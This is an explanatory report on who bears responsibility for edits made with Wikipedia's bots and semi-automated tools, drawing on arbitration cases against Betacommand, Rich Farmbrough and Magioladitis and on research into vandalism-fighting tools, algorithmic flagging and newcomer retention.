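### Explaining and repairing edits

In a 2017 decision, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee unanimously adopted the principle that editors must respond appropriately to questions about their actions and justify those actions where needed. This applies to assisted edits too. But Wikipedia's bot policy requires only bot operators to repair damage from their edits. An editor who has used an assisted tool to put 300 wrong corrections into articles must stop, but the policy doesn't require them to fix the errors.

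A bot operator's duty to repair damage applies even if the operator wasn't careless. The operator whose AutoWikiBrowser bot blanked about 160 articles suspected a fault in the program but still undid the damage. It makes sense to give operators this job because they know which pages the bot edited and what it was supposed to do. Most AutoWikiBrowser users know the same things about their own runs, so they should probably have the same duty.

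Operators must also answer questions promptly and politely as a condition of running the bot. Some set up a page that lets other editors switch the bot off, but the operators remain fully responsible for its edits and can't blame an accident on someone else for not switching it off.

Administrators may run semi-automated tools for administrative work from their own accounts, but under the policy they are responsible if those tools go wrong. Neglect counts as misuse of administrator tools, and they can lose their administrator status for it. The wording is stricter than for ordinary assisted editing, probably because the damage is harder for others to fix. Any editor can revert a bad edit, but only an administrator can restore a deleted page. An administrator who runs a fully automatic administrator bot must shut it down at the first sign of incorrect behaviour.

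### When a bot edits at somebody's request

Some bots make edits that other people have asked for, so the page history may name a bot whose operator never saw the request.

Under the bot policy, edits that a bot makes at a user's request should preferably come from that user's own account. If that isn't possible, for example because the action needs permissions the user doesn't have, the bot may use its own account on three conditions: disclosure, verification and competence. The bot usually discloses who directed the edit through a link in the edit summary, and it can verify that user's identity with a wiki login or a non-trivial password. Competence means that the user knows how to stay within consensus.

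Disclosure is of little use without verification, because a user could enter somebody else's name and direct the complaints to that person. The policy allows stronger checks if the bot performs sensitive actions.

Competence is much harder to check than a password, because a program can't test whether a person understands the rules for merging two articles. An operator could admit only users who hold a particular right or have made a certain number of edits, as several patrol tools do. That would keep out complete beginners, but it wouldn't show that an experienced editor knew the subject.

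The policy doesn't divide the blame if such an edit goes wrong. Suppose a user asks a bot to replace a template on 40 pages, but chooses five that should have kept the old one. If the bot also deletes a paragraph from every page, the fault is in the operator's program. The operator has to restore the paragraphs and is arguably responsible for the five templates too, because operators remain responsible for their bot accounts' edits. Disclosing the user's name at least lets other editors raise the bad choice with that user.

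### What falls to tool authors and to those who approve a task

The bot policy contains few rules for developers of assisted-editing tools. They may control who uses their tools, and the policy encourages but does not require them to publish their source code. It does not oblige them to repair the results of a bad default setting.

An editor who accepts AutoWikiBrowser's default general fixes on page after page may receive a standard message, Wikipedia's *AutoWikiBrowser/Warnings/Insignificant edits*, which says that many of their edits "seem to be trivial" and that they could lose the right to use the program. The message also points them to the program's automatic skip options. If people need those options to stay within the rules, there is a good case for turning the relevant ones on by default.

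RedWarn's page strongly discourages overusing a single "quick rollback" reason, since this may put off newer editors. It also discourages using the tool to carry out several actions at once in ways that violate the bot policy. The developers who provided these shortcuts could presumably also have made the program pause when someone gave the same reason forty times in a row. A written warning takes less work, but it relies entirely on users to restrain themselves.

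The Arbitration Committee dealt with this problem twice in 2017, in two cases about an editor called Magioladitis. In the first, it encouraged the community to review the list of general fixes carefully, as The Signpost (2017), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported. In the second, it made anyone who used the general fixes responsible for keeping their editing within policy. These positions are compatible, because a user can be at fault for saving a pointless edit while the people who maintain the list also have good reason to stop the program from suggesting it.

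Approval by the Bot Approvals Group gives an operator some protection, because it is evidence that other people wanted the edits. The approval doesn't protect the operator if the bot does something else or does the approved task badly. If the approval was a mistake, anyone may ask for a re-examination, which may lead to new conditions or a loss of approval. The policy has no penalty for the volunteers who made the mistake.

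According to the policy, agreement among a small group on a quiet talk page has frequently led to controversy when the wider community found out. Operators can't fully protect themselves against this. With MalnadachBot, for example, a member of the group had reportedly widened the task, so blaming the operator alone for its scope would have been unfair.

One arbitrator had raised a related worry in 2008, during a case about another bot. The arbitrator understood the group's job as checking that bots worked properly, and was uneasy about also treating its approval as a policy decision. A bot can do exactly what its operator intended and still make edits that nobody should have approved.

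### Betacommand and the failure of milder restrictions

That case concerned BetacommandBot, which tagged copyrighted images that lacked the documentation Wikipedia requires for their use. The bot was fully automated, so nobody approved its notices one by one. But the later restrictions on its operator, Betacommand, show what editors tried when they no longer trusted him to check repetitive work.

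The Arbitration Committee removed Betacommand's administrator status in 2007 for a series of errors and misjudgments, some involving automated tools. When his bot led to a second case, the committee's *Requests for arbitration/Betacommand 2/Proposed decision* credited him with a very large part in enforcing the image rules, across tens of thousands of files. But according to the same draft, he had retaliated against a critic in February 2008 by having the bot post about 50 notices on the critic's talk page about images the critic had no connection to. The draft also found that he had let users opt out of notices only if they gave up the right to complain about his bots, and that he had run tasks the Bot Approvals Group hadn't approved.

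Arbitrators considered a principle that bot operators, like administrators, have "a heightened responsibility to the community" and must respond reasonably to questions. The reasoning was that Betacommand, through the bot's notices, in effect spoke for the project to the recipients, many of whom were new editors.

The remedies were mild. The Signpost's *The Report on Lengthy Litigation* (2008) lists instructions to stay civil, avoid personal attacks and keep the bot within policy, and a request to be more responsive to good-faith questions. These measures depended on Betacommand's cooperation and didn't settle the dispute.

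The community then imposed restrictions that were easier to enforce. He could average no more than four edits a minute over any ten minutes, had to review each change before saving it, and had to propose any pattern of edits affecting more than 25 pages before starting. Four edits a minute is a fifth of the normal limit for bots and leaves fifteen seconds for each page.

Anyone could check whether he had kept to the speed limit from the times in his list of contributions, and could usually tell whether he had proposed a task. The duty to review each edit was the most relevant to the errors people feared, but others could infer a breach only from a bad result. The speed limit was a rough substitute for that duty, since it gave him time to read each diff but did not make him read it.

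In February 2012 the committee concluded that the community's restrictions on Betacommand, who by then edited as Δ, had failed (Lord Roem and Zhang, 2012, *Betacommand 3 closed, proposed decision in Civility enforcement, AUSC candidates announced*). He had ignored them several times and was still not communicating appropriately. The arbitrators voted 10 to 6 to replace the restrictions with a ban from the whole site for at least a year. To return, he had to describe the editing he planned and show that he understood what had led to the ban, and the community would then review his request.

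The failure suggests that a limit on pace can't make up for a refusal to discuss the edits. It doesn't prove that speed limits are useless, because the editor sometimes ignored this one. A site ban is more reliable, but it ends the useful work too. According to the Arbitration Committee's *Arbitration/Requests/Clarification and Amendment*, a request to amend the case arrived in November 2017, more than five years after the ban.

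### Rich Farmbrough and a ban on "any automation whatsoever"

In May 2012, a few months after banning Betacommand, the committee removed Rich Farmbrough's administrator status in a case about disruptive editing and automation. He could keep editing, but the remedy in Wikipedia's index of arbitration decisions barred him from using "any automation whatsoever". Others were to assume that any edits that reasonably appeared automated were automated.

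Under the general rule on bot-like editing, how an editor made the edits is irrelevant in a dispute about bad edits. This remedy depended on how the edits were made, but that was hard to prove, so it relied on whether they looked automated. Farmbrough could therefore have broken the ban by typing the same correct change into fifty articles by hand.

That was hard on Farmbrough, but the alternative was weak. Kirill Lokshin, the arbitrator who drafted the decision, pointed to Farmbrough's history of using automation without disclosing it. The Signpost's *R&I review closed, Rich Farmbrough near closure* (2012) reported that Lokshin thought the committee had no effective way to enforce the remedy short of banning Farmbrough from editing. By the end of the vote, only one other arbitrator still supported a site ban. Courcelles, another arbitrator, called a ban "too draconian". A reader commenting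 on the report thought even the milder decision was draconian, because the case rested mainly on objections to minor edits.

Within a week people disagreed about what "automation" meant. The editor Nobody Ent asked the committee to narrow the wording, since even a template is a kind of automation. According to Lord Roem (2012) in *No open arbitration cases pending*, the arbitrator Jclemens called this a strawman and argued that, in context, automation clearly meant anything that let an editor change many pages in rapid succession. The editor Hammersoft answered that people still didn't know whether Twinkle or Huggle qualified.

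Jclemens's reading was sensible but narrower than the words "any automation whatsoever". It would plainly allow templates and probably prohibit Huggle. Whether it would prohibit Twinkle is unclear, because a person can use Twinkle once a week or use it to work quickly through recent changes. In a comment on Lord Roem's report, Nobody Ent wrote that one of the committee's clerks had removed Farmbrough's rollback right because of the ruling, and that an arbitrator had restored it. Farmbrough had some reason to complain about the ban if the people administering it couldn't agree on its scope.

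The arbitrator AGK confirmed that Farmbrough had kept making automated edits with a modified copy of AutoWikiBrowser, according to The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2012) of 4 June. AGK used CheckUser, which lets a few trusted editors inspect technical records about an account. Arbitrators then proposed five alternative motions to block or ban him.

Within about three weeks, the remedy had failed to stop the automation. Lokshin had been right to doubt that Farmbrough would comply, but not entirely right about enforcement, because technical records exposed the breach. The presumption that edits that looked automated were automated was therefore unnecessary, though it would have mattered if Farmbrough had used a tool that left no distinctive record.

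In December 2015 the committee relaxed the ban, letting Farmbrough use automation again on his own user pages and on the pages where Wikipedia keeps database reports, subject to the ordinary bot policy (*Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 11*). Mistakes on those pages would do little harm to readers. The new limit is also easier to apply than a definition of automation, since anyone can see which page an edit changed.

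### Magioladitis and edits that people wanted

The two Magioladitis cases raised a different problem, because the disputed change had community support. MediaWiki automatically turned some book numbers, or ISBNs, into links, and in March 2017 editors agreed that bots could replace these links with a template.

Magioladitis was an administrator who ran a bot called Yobot. In his first arbitration case, which ended that same month, the Arbitration Committee had restricted him from making semi-automated edits that didn't affect the visible page and barred him from unblocking his own bot. It had also reminded him not to use his main account to continue edits for which someone had stopped or blocked the bot.

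By 18 June, two other bots had approval to make the ISBN change. Magioladitis requested approval for Yobot to do the same work along with general fixes. On 21 June, while that request was still pending, he began making the edits from his main account with AutoWikiBrowser, apparently using Yobot's code.

The first objection came 85 minutes later. He carried on until a second editor complained on 24 June, and made his last edit in that series four minutes later. He started again on 30 June. He believed that a request from one editor shouldn't oblige him to stop, although two editors had asked him to. He explained that he wanted to make general fixes at the same time, many of which the rules would have prohibited as cosmetic if he had made them alone.

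The committee found that he had disregarded the spirit of its earlier reminder. The reminder's wording covered edits for which his bot had been stopped or blocked, but not edits for which the bot was still awaiting approval. Even so, he must have known that the pending request was meant to settle whether he could do this work automatically.

In one principle of its decision, the committee restated the rule on bot-like editing, but mentioned only errors that an attentive human would not make and left out edits contrary to consensus. It added a separate principle that the number of edits per minute is irrelevant in a dispute. An editor who has made a number of similar edits in a short time must stop and discuss them if others raise concerns.

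The requirement is only to stop for a discussion, so one unreasonable objection need not end a large task. The delay would have mattered very little here because two bots were already replacing the links.

The committee closed the case in September 2017 with much stronger remedies, and changed one of them in January 2020:

| Remedy for Magioladitis | Vote in 2017 | After the 2020 motion |
|---|---|---|
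| No purely cosmetic edits, except in approved bot tasks that specifically allow them | 12–0 | Still in force |
| No discussion of the policy on cosmetic edits, apart from specific questions about his own bot tasks | 11–1, with one abstention | Unchanged |
| No editing with AutoWikiBrowser or similar tools, except by his bots on approved tasks | 12–0 | Lifted, with a year's probation |
| No automated edits from his main account | 13–0 | Unchanged |
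| Loss of administrator status, with the right to apply again | 12–0 | Unchanged |

The third remedy allowed him to run fully automatic bots but not to approve each edit himself in AutoWikiBrowser. The committee didn't trust his judgment about what to include, so his approval of each edit gave little reassurance, even though people usually assume that human review makes editing safer. Allowing bots made sense in his case because an approved bot has a fixed task that other people have examined, while an AutoWikiBrowser user can add general fixes to a run at any time.

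The remedies from the first case had failed within about three months. The AutoWikiBrowser ban seems to have worked better, since arbitrators voted 9–0 to lift it after a little over two years. They were willing to trust him again, but the vote doesn't show whether the ban had changed his habits or only kept him away from the tool. The probation was a cautious way to find out, because for a year any administrator not involved in the dispute could restore the ban without a new case.

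### Making a mass change before others can object

Magioladitis argued in his statement to the committee that the conflicts had not affected readers. Even if he was right, an editor with a fast tool can make it very difficult for others to refuse a change. If someone used AutoWikiBrowser to make 2,000 disputed edits in an afternoon, an opponent undoing them by hand at thirty seconds each would need nearly seventeen hours.

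In a 2009 case about removing links from dates in articles, the committee adopted a principle against this, known as *fait accompli* (an accomplished fact). Under this principle, editors who know that others dispute a large set of similar edits should try to resolve the dispute through discussion. They shouldn't use repetition or volume to present opponents with a finished change or wear them down until they can't contest it. The principle also applies when many people make a few edits each.

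The 2009 decision halted mass removal of date links until the community had approved a process and notified the committee. Any bots doing the work then had to run in a manner the Bot Approvals Group approved. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2009) records that the committee also imposed remedies on 21 editors, ranging from admonitions to site bans. The halt was a good remedy for the immediate problem because it applied to everyone, and nobody had to prove which edits came from a script. But it didn't restore links already removed, so the side that acted first may keep many of its changes.

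Cosmetic edits are even harder to undo under the bot policy, because reverting one is itself a cosmetic edit. If the change would have been acceptable as part of a more substantial edit, the policy advises people to leave it in place and report the problem to the operator. This prevents a second wave of pointless edits, but it also means that changes made without agreement usually stay.

Editors later turned the committee's wording into a separate page, *Fait accompli*. According to its talk page, one editor labelled it a guideline in March 2011. Another later made it an essay, which is a page of advice without the force of a rule, because they thought the editing policy already covered the point. The principle therefore matters mostly when editors or arbitrators apply it in a particular dispute.

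### Does the person who clicks take too much of the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when a complex system fails. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect a technology's reputation, despite having had limited control over the technology.

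One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A light on the control panel showed that the system had signalled a valve to close, but not whether it had closed. The valve had stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and it was easy to blame them for a mistake that the panel's design had made more likely.

Elish's argument is most persuasive for the Wikipedia tools that do the most to direct a user's attention. If a Huggle reviewer reverts a good edit, the page history shows the reviewer's name but not how the queue and earlier warnings led to that decision. An AutoWikiBrowser user may miss a false statement that the program added among several harmless fixes. Under the full-responsibility notices, the user would take the blame in both cases.

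But a Wikipedia editor has more freedom than an operator in a nuclear emergency. Nobody has to approve an AutoWikiBrowser edit within seconds, and the user can skip the page, turn off the general fixes or stop for the day. Users also often write the find-and-replace rules themselves, and someone whose own rule causes the errors can't reasonably claim to be taking the blame for somebody else's design.

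The arbitration cases also offer only limited support for the criticism. The committee punished Betacommand, Farmbrough and Magioladitis largely for what they did after others objected or imposed restrictions, and no change to a tool's defaults would have prevented that. According to Opabinia regalis, the arbitrator who drafted the first Magioladitis decision, the committee focused heavily on asking the community to define cosmetic edits more clearly and included only a mild remedy for Magioladitis himself. The community rewrote the policy on cosmetic edits between March and May 2017.

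Elish's point is more useful for the ordinary mistakes that never reach the committee. If twenty people make the same bad edit with the same default setting, warning each of them is a slow way to fix the setting. The person who saved the edit should still correct it, but tool authors should treat repeated mistakes as evidence that the tool may be at fault. Most tool authors are volunteers, and heavy penalties might drive them away, but changing a faulty default is much less to ask.

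### Whether patrol tools erode Wikipedia's moral order

The philosopher Paul B. de Laat was more concerned about the people whose edits the tools select for review. In *The use of software tools and autonomous bots against vandalism* (2015), he argued that patrol software was eroding the moral order of a project that presents itself as open to everyone. Administrators give the more powerful tools only to trusted users, which adds a layer of hierarchy. The software profiles contributors by reputation and by features such as whether they have registered an account, so some people face more suspicion before anyone has read what they wrote.

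De Laat also thought the system encouraged too much surveillance and rewarded quantity over quality. He worried that people would lose the moral skills this work requires as bots took it over. His most serious objection was to secrecy. Wikipedia's basic software lets anyone see the history of a page, but the average user can't understand how the anti-vandalism system decides which edits look suspicious. This makes it hard to discuss whether the system is fair.

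The complaint about hierarchy is the easiest to answer. If everyone had full access to Huggle, careless or malicious users could do damage much faster, including by wrongly reverting other people's edits. Restricting access creates some hierarchy, but that seems an acceptable drawback if it makes it possible to take a powerful tool away from a bad reviewer.

Profiling is harder to defend, though reviewers can't read every edit and have to choose which to read first. If unregistered users do commit more vandalism, checking their edits first will protect more readers. But it also makes a good edit from an unregistered user more likely to reach a hurried reviewer than an equally good edit from a registered user. The ranking is fairer if reviewers use it only to decide what to read first and judge each edit by its contents. Huggle makes this harder by showing the editor's warning level along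 with the diff.

The fear that people will lose their moral skills is more speculative, and it applies more to fully automatic bots than to semi-automated tools. A Huggle user still has to decide whether an edit is vandalism or an honest mistake, and may get more practice at this than someone who patrols by hand. The quality of that practice depends on how long they spend on each decision.

De Laat's objection to secrecy remains the most convincing. Wikipedians can reply that reverts and warnings are public and that each assisted revert shows who made it, so an author can ask that person for an explanation. The reviewer should be able to justify the revert from the text of the edit, but may not know why the software put the edit at the front of the queue, since a machine-learning score doesn't come with a reason. The author may therefore have no way to find out why the software singled them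 out.

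## How well people check what the tools propose, and the effect on newcomers

A page history records that someone approved an edit but not whether they read it, so researchers have relied on indirect evidence. They have measured how long bad edits stay in articles, how much more often reviewers revert edits that software has flagged, and whether newcomers keep editing after their edits are reverted.

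Much of this evidence is old. The percentages from the studies of newcomers describe Wikipedia from 2001 to 2011, and those from the study of flags describe it from January 2019 to March 2020.

### How quickly people reverted vandalism without ClueBot NG

ClueBot NG, the anti-vandalism bot, stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the outages as natural experiments. While the bot was down, bad edits lasted almost twice as long before someone reverted them. People at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they caught up later. In a blog post, Geiger (2013) wrote that the paper also charted how quickly bots, unassisted people and people using tools, whom he called "cyborgs", reviewed edits.

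The doubling applies to the whole system, bots included, and doesn't mean that human reviewers slowed down. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that by mid-2012 ClueBot NG was reverting more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. Suppose a bot handles half of all vandalism in five seconds and people handle the other half in ten minutes. The average is about five minutes. If the bot stops and people handle everything at the same speed as before, the average rises to ten minutes.

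The outages are evidence that people could do the bot's work, though far more slowly. They provide little evidence of how well people judged the edits, because the study measured how soon someone removed them. The edits the bot would have caught were also fairly easy to judge, since a fully automatic bot catches only the most blatant vandalism.

### What a coloured flag does to a reviewer's decision

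MediaWiki's own filters for recent changes and watchlists can mark an edit with a coloured dot. At the time of the study, the colour depended on the edit's score from ORES's "damaging" model. A yellow dot meant "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". Reviewers could also see whether the author had registered an account and whether the account had a user page, where editors introduce themselves. New editors often don't have a user page yet.

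In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) isolated the effect of the dots by looking only at edits close to the score at which a dot appears. They needed this restriction because flagged edits are worse on average than unflagged ones. Suppose the threshold is 0.60. Edits that score 0.599 and 0.601 are about equally likely to be damaging, but only the second gets a dot. If reviewers revert edits just above the threshold much more often than edits just below it, the dot is almost certainly the reason.

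Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. The model that TeBlunthuis and colleagues used can be written as:

`log(P / (1 − P)) = a(s − c) + tF + b(s − c)F + w`

Here P is the probability that someone other than the author reverts the edit within 48 hours, s is the edit's score, and c is the threshold. F is 1 if the edit has the flag and 0 if it doesn't, and w allows for differences between language editions. Reverts become more common as scores rise, even without the flag, and the terms with a and b account for that slope on each side of the threshold. The jump at the threshold, t, measures the effect of the flag.

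The study covered 23 language editions and left out edits by bots. It used only edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. About 14.2 million of these were near the yellow threshold, 2.3 million near the orange and 395,000 near the red. The researchers fitted their models to weighted samples.

On English Wikipedia, the estimated chance of a revert jumped from just under 6% to about 17% at the yellow threshold, from 25% to 47% at the orange, and from 73% to 80% at the red. The yellow result is surprising because reviewers saw yellow dots only if they had changed their settings, though many active reviewers presumably had.

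An edit that scored just above the orange threshold was therefore nearly twice as likely to be reverted as one that scored just below, although the edits were about equally good. Reviewers may have shown automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Or the dot may have led them to open edits they would otherwise have passed over, which they then judged properly. Revert rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations. About half the edits just above the threshold survived, so reviewers didn't revert everything the software flagged, but some of those edits may have survived because nobody looked at them.

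#### Registered and unregistered authors

The flags affected some authors much more than others:

| Threshold | Author | Reverted just below | Reverted just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Yellow | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Yellow | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Yellow | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Orange | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
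| Orange | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

These estimates come from separately fitted models, so the groups don't average out exactly to the overall figures.

Just below the orange threshold, reviewers reverted unregistered authors more than twice as often as registered authors whose edits had similar scores. Just above it, the gap was about 6 percentage points, down from 18. TeBlunthuis and colleagues concluded that reviewers had been watching unregistered authors closely and missing similar problems in registered authors' edits until the flags drew attention to them.

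This partly answers de Laat's complaint that patrol software encourages profiling, because a score can direct attention to the edit instead of the author's status. But the gap narrowed because reverts of registered authors' edits rose sharply, while reverts of unregistered authors' edits also rose. The result is fairer only if most of the extra reverts were correct.

At the red threshold, by contrast, the flag had a larger effect on unregistered authors. This result is less reliable because bots on some of the wikis automatically reverted edits above that threshold.

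At the yellow threshold, the flag widened the gap between registered authors with and without a user page. The study suggests that reviewers may not have been especially suspicious of people without user pages, or that the model's own bias against those people made their flagged edits look worse than they were. Another possibility is that a flag replaces some of the clues reviewers use about an author and reinforces others. The data aren't enough to choose between these explanations, because chance determined which side of a threshold a borderline edit fell on, but not who had a user page.

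#### Whether the extra reverts were right

The study estimated mistakes by counting "controversial" reverts, those that a third editor later undid. For unregistered authors, flagging lowered the controversial share of reverts from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red. It had no clear effect at the yellow threshold, or at any threshold for registered authors without user pages.

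TeBlunthuis and colleagues took the decrease as evidence that flags help reviewers make fewer unfair reverts. A revert of a flagged edit is slightly less likely to be controversial, meaning that somebody else considers it wrong. But reviewers revert so many more flagged edits that more authors receive a controversial revert. Together, the two sets of estimates for the orange threshold imply about 335 reverts per 1,000 unflagged edits by unregistered authors, about 10 of them controversial, and about 502 reverts per 1,000 flagged edits, about 14 of them controversial.

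Counting controversial reverts also misses many mistakes, because a revert is counted only if a third editor notices it, disagrees with it, and undoes it. An unfair revert on a rarely visited page may never be undone, particularly if the person whose edit was reverted was new and left.

The results apply only to edits near the thresholds, and the researchers couldn't tell whether total reverts rose when the filters were introduced. They questioned whether designers should use thresholds at all, since a tiny difference in score can greatly change an author's chances of being reverted. Huggle's ranked queue avoids this jump.

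### Good-faith newcomers after 2006

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether Wikipedia was driving away people who would have become useful contributors.

To do this, they had to separate well-meaning newcomers from vandals. They took a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedia volunteers read each newcomer's first session of edits with the dates hidden, so they wouldn't judge one period more harshly than another. They sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people who did damage for fun, people who meant well but contributed nothing useful, and people who made valuable contributions.

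The raters often disagreed about these four categories. They agreed much more often on whether a newcomer was at least acting in good faith, and 93.6% of their ratings on that question matched the group's. The study therefore combined the well-meaning and valuable newcomers as "desirable". Their share fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed fairly steady, so a drop in newcomer quality can't easily explain the decline that followed.

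What happened to the desirable newcomers changed sharply over the next year:

| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit from their first session reverted | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Edited again two to six months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each half-year had about 80 desirable newcomers, and the number who survived fell from roughly 20 to 9. But survival didn't recover in later years, so the drop was probably real even if its size is uncertain.

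The increase in reverts is too small to explain most of the drop in newcomer survival directly. It affected about an extra 12% of desirable newcomers, and only about a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed. Even if the reverts drove all of those away, overall survival would have fallen by about three percentage points, but it fell by about fourteen. Deleted articles and reverts after the first session may account for some of the difference.

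#### The added effect of a revert made with a tool

Halfaker and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how a newcomer's experiences in the first session affected their odds of surviving. The model also included the year, the number of edits the newcomer made, and whether another editor sent them a message. Among 1,708 desirable newcomers, a revert lowered the odds of survival by about 39%. If the reviewer used a tool, the odds fell by a further 88%.

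On these estimates, a newcomer who would otherwise have a 20% chance of staying would have about a 13% chance after an ordinary revert and less than a 2% chance after one made with a tool.

That second figure is very uncertain. The p-value was 0.047, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the 95% confidence interval for the additional reduction in odds runs from about 3% to 99%. Tool-made reverts might therefore be hardly worse than other reverts, or they might drive away nearly everyone who receives one. A separate sample of 100,000 newcomers gave a much more precise estimate of about 49%, but it included vandals, whom the tools are meant to discourage.

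The newcomers in the model weren't randomly assigned to different kinds of revert. Well-meaning newcomers whose edits had serious problems may have been more likely to be reviewed by a Huggle user than those whose edits had only a small problem. The two groups might have stayed on Wikipedia at different rates whatever tool the reviewer used.

The timing also suggests that the tools did not cause the whole decline. They accounted for none of the reverts of desirable newcomers in early 2006 and 40% by 2010, but newcomer survival had already fallen by early 2007. The growing use of tools better explains why survival stayed low. In the model, newcomers also became less likely to stay with each passing year, even after allowing for reverts and deletions, so something else was probably driving people away too.

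#### Whether the reviewer replied

A revert does less harm if the newcomer can find out what went wrong. Wikipedia's essay "Bold, revert, discuss" advises people to make changes boldly and to discuss any revert on the article's talk page.

Halfaker and colleagues looked for newcomers who followed this advice. They counted cases in which someone who had registered less than a month earlier wrote on the talk page within a week of being reverted. They then checked whether the more experienced editor who had reverted them wrote there within another week. Editors who had reverted by hand did so 56% of the time in 2010, down from a peak of 67% in 2005. Across the study, the rate was 53% for Twinkle users, around 30% for rollback users and 7% for Huggle users.

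Twinkle and Huggle both make reverting quick, but Huggle users replied to newcomers less often. They have to leave the queue to reply, whereas Twinkle users are already on Wikipedia. Huggle users also probably handled more obvious vandalism, where a reply may have seemed pointless, and the count missed any answers they left on the newcomer's own talk page. These factors could explain some of the gap, but it is very large.

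Newcomers also tried to talk to bots and other software that had reverted their edits. The study found 2,250 such attempts by 918 people, but no major bot was programmed to answer.

### Rival explanations, and the case for patrol tools

Earlier researchers had suggested that Wikipedia was running out of work. If most articles already exist and contain the basic facts, newcomers have less to add. Halfaker and colleagues replied that only 14,072 articles, or 0.362%, had reached a "good" standard, and that many of the 1,000 most important were still poor.

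This reply is only partly convincing. An article can need a lot of work and still offer little that a beginner can do, because reorganising twenty paragraphs is much harder than adding a missing date. According to the study itself, the articles newcomers worked on in 2009 were four times as long as those they worked on in 2004, and other editors were more likely to reject contributions to longer articles.

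Wikipedia was also becoming stricter. In 2006 its co-founder Jimmy Wales urged volunteers to focus on quality over quantity. After a scandal over false claims about the journalist John Seigenthaler, editors tightened the rules for biographies of living people and told each other to remove badly sourced accusations immediately. These changes would have increased reverts even without Huggle, and they fit the timing of the sharp rise in 2006 and 2007 better than the spread of tools does.

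The rules also became harder for newcomers to influence. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 the number of proposals had fallen to 16. Newer editors were also more likely than experienced ones to have their changes to policy pages reverted. A newcomer who disagreed with how a reviewer applied a rule therefore had less chance of changing the rule.

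Wikipedia may also have needed fewer editors once the main articles existed. That would still be a poor reason to lose people who wanted to help, because a project with enough editors for its present work can lack people who would do other work. Women made only 9% of edits, according to research the study cites, and articles of particular interest to women were shorter.

In the same study, Halfaker and colleagues accept that the patrol tools greatly reduced the effort needed to remove damage, and that quality would probably suffer without them. ClueBot NG reverted 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, which would take people about 670 hours at one minute each. Huggle and Twinkle users deal with much of what the bot misses, including damage that only a person can recognise.

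That is a good argument for fast tools, but not for every feature they have. Huggle made it easier to accept or reject an edit than to correct a useful one with a formatting mistake. Halfaker and colleagues suspected this had encouraged reviewers to revert contributions that earlier editors would have rewritten. They didn't measure how often that happened, but it is plausible when a tool gives reviewers a long queue and two choices.

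### Newcomers' first messages and the Huggle warning experiment

By 2011, most new users got their first talk page message from a semi-automated or fully automated tool. Geiger put the share at "almost 75%" in an interview with Skomorokh and Tony1 (2011), in *The Huggle Experiment*. According to Halfaker and colleagues, the share had passed half by late 2007 and reached 75% by mid-2008. A later paper by some of the same researchers dates the 75% figure to 2010, so the year is less certain than the figure itself.

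The figure combines messages from bots with messages that a person chose to send through Huggle or Twinkle, so it doesn't show how often human reviewers made the wrong decision. It still shows that the wording of a few templates could matter a lot, since thousands of people saw them before any personal message.

A reader commenting on the interview guessed that more than half of new users were vandals or people trying to promote websites. The raters in the newcomer study put about 80% of newcomers in the good-faith categories. The raters judged first sessions from a random sample, while patrollers see edits the software has flagged as suspicious. Spending hours reviewing those edits could easily make newcomers in general look worse than they are.

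At the end of 2011, researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation tested whether a better warning would keep more newcomers editing (Faulkner, Walling and Pinchuk, *Etiquette in Wikipedia*, 2012). They had Huggle choose at random between the standard first warning and a new version. The Huggle user didn't know which version the newcomer would receive. One new version was shorter and used simpler language. Another was more personal and less accusatory, and acknowledged that the newcomer had probably meant well. A third combined the two.

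The researchers compared the number of edits each newcomer made before the warning with the number in the following three days. They calculated the change as a proportion of earlier activity:

`(edits before − edits after) / edits before`

Someone who made ten edits before the warning would score 0.6 if they made four afterwards and −0.2 if they made twelve. Lower scores are better because they mean the person's activity fell less or increased.

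For people with at least five edits before the warning, the results were:

| New wording | People who received it | People who received the standard wording | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 26 | 44 | 0.0315 |
| More personal | 29 | 35 | 0.135 |
| Shorter and more personal | 32 | 32 | 0.0124 |

All three new versions did better than the standard one, and the improvement was statistically significant for the shorter and combined versions. The p-value for the personal version doesn't match the figures beside it, which imply a value of about 0.007. At least one of these numbers must be a misprint, so it is unclear whether the personal version's improvement was significant.

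Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the earlier comparison of newcomers, but the experiment has weaknesses. The groups were very small compared with the roughly 20,000 first warnings that new accounts received each month. The researchers chose the three-day period after seeing that it often gave the largest effect, which makes a chance difference more likely to look important. They also excluded anyone whom an administrator later blocked, which would have made the groups less comparable if the wording affected who went on to cause trouble.

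Three days is also too short to tell whether someone will become a regular editor, and the count includes bad edits as well as good ones. The experiment is a good reason to use shorter and kinder warnings, since changing a template takes almost no work, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so would reverse the decline in editors.

### Snuggle and the search for good newcomers

Some researchers who had criticised patrol tools later built a different kind of tool. *Snuggle*, a 2014 paper by Halfaker, Geiger and Terveen, describes a program for finding well-meaning newcomers in trouble and helping them.

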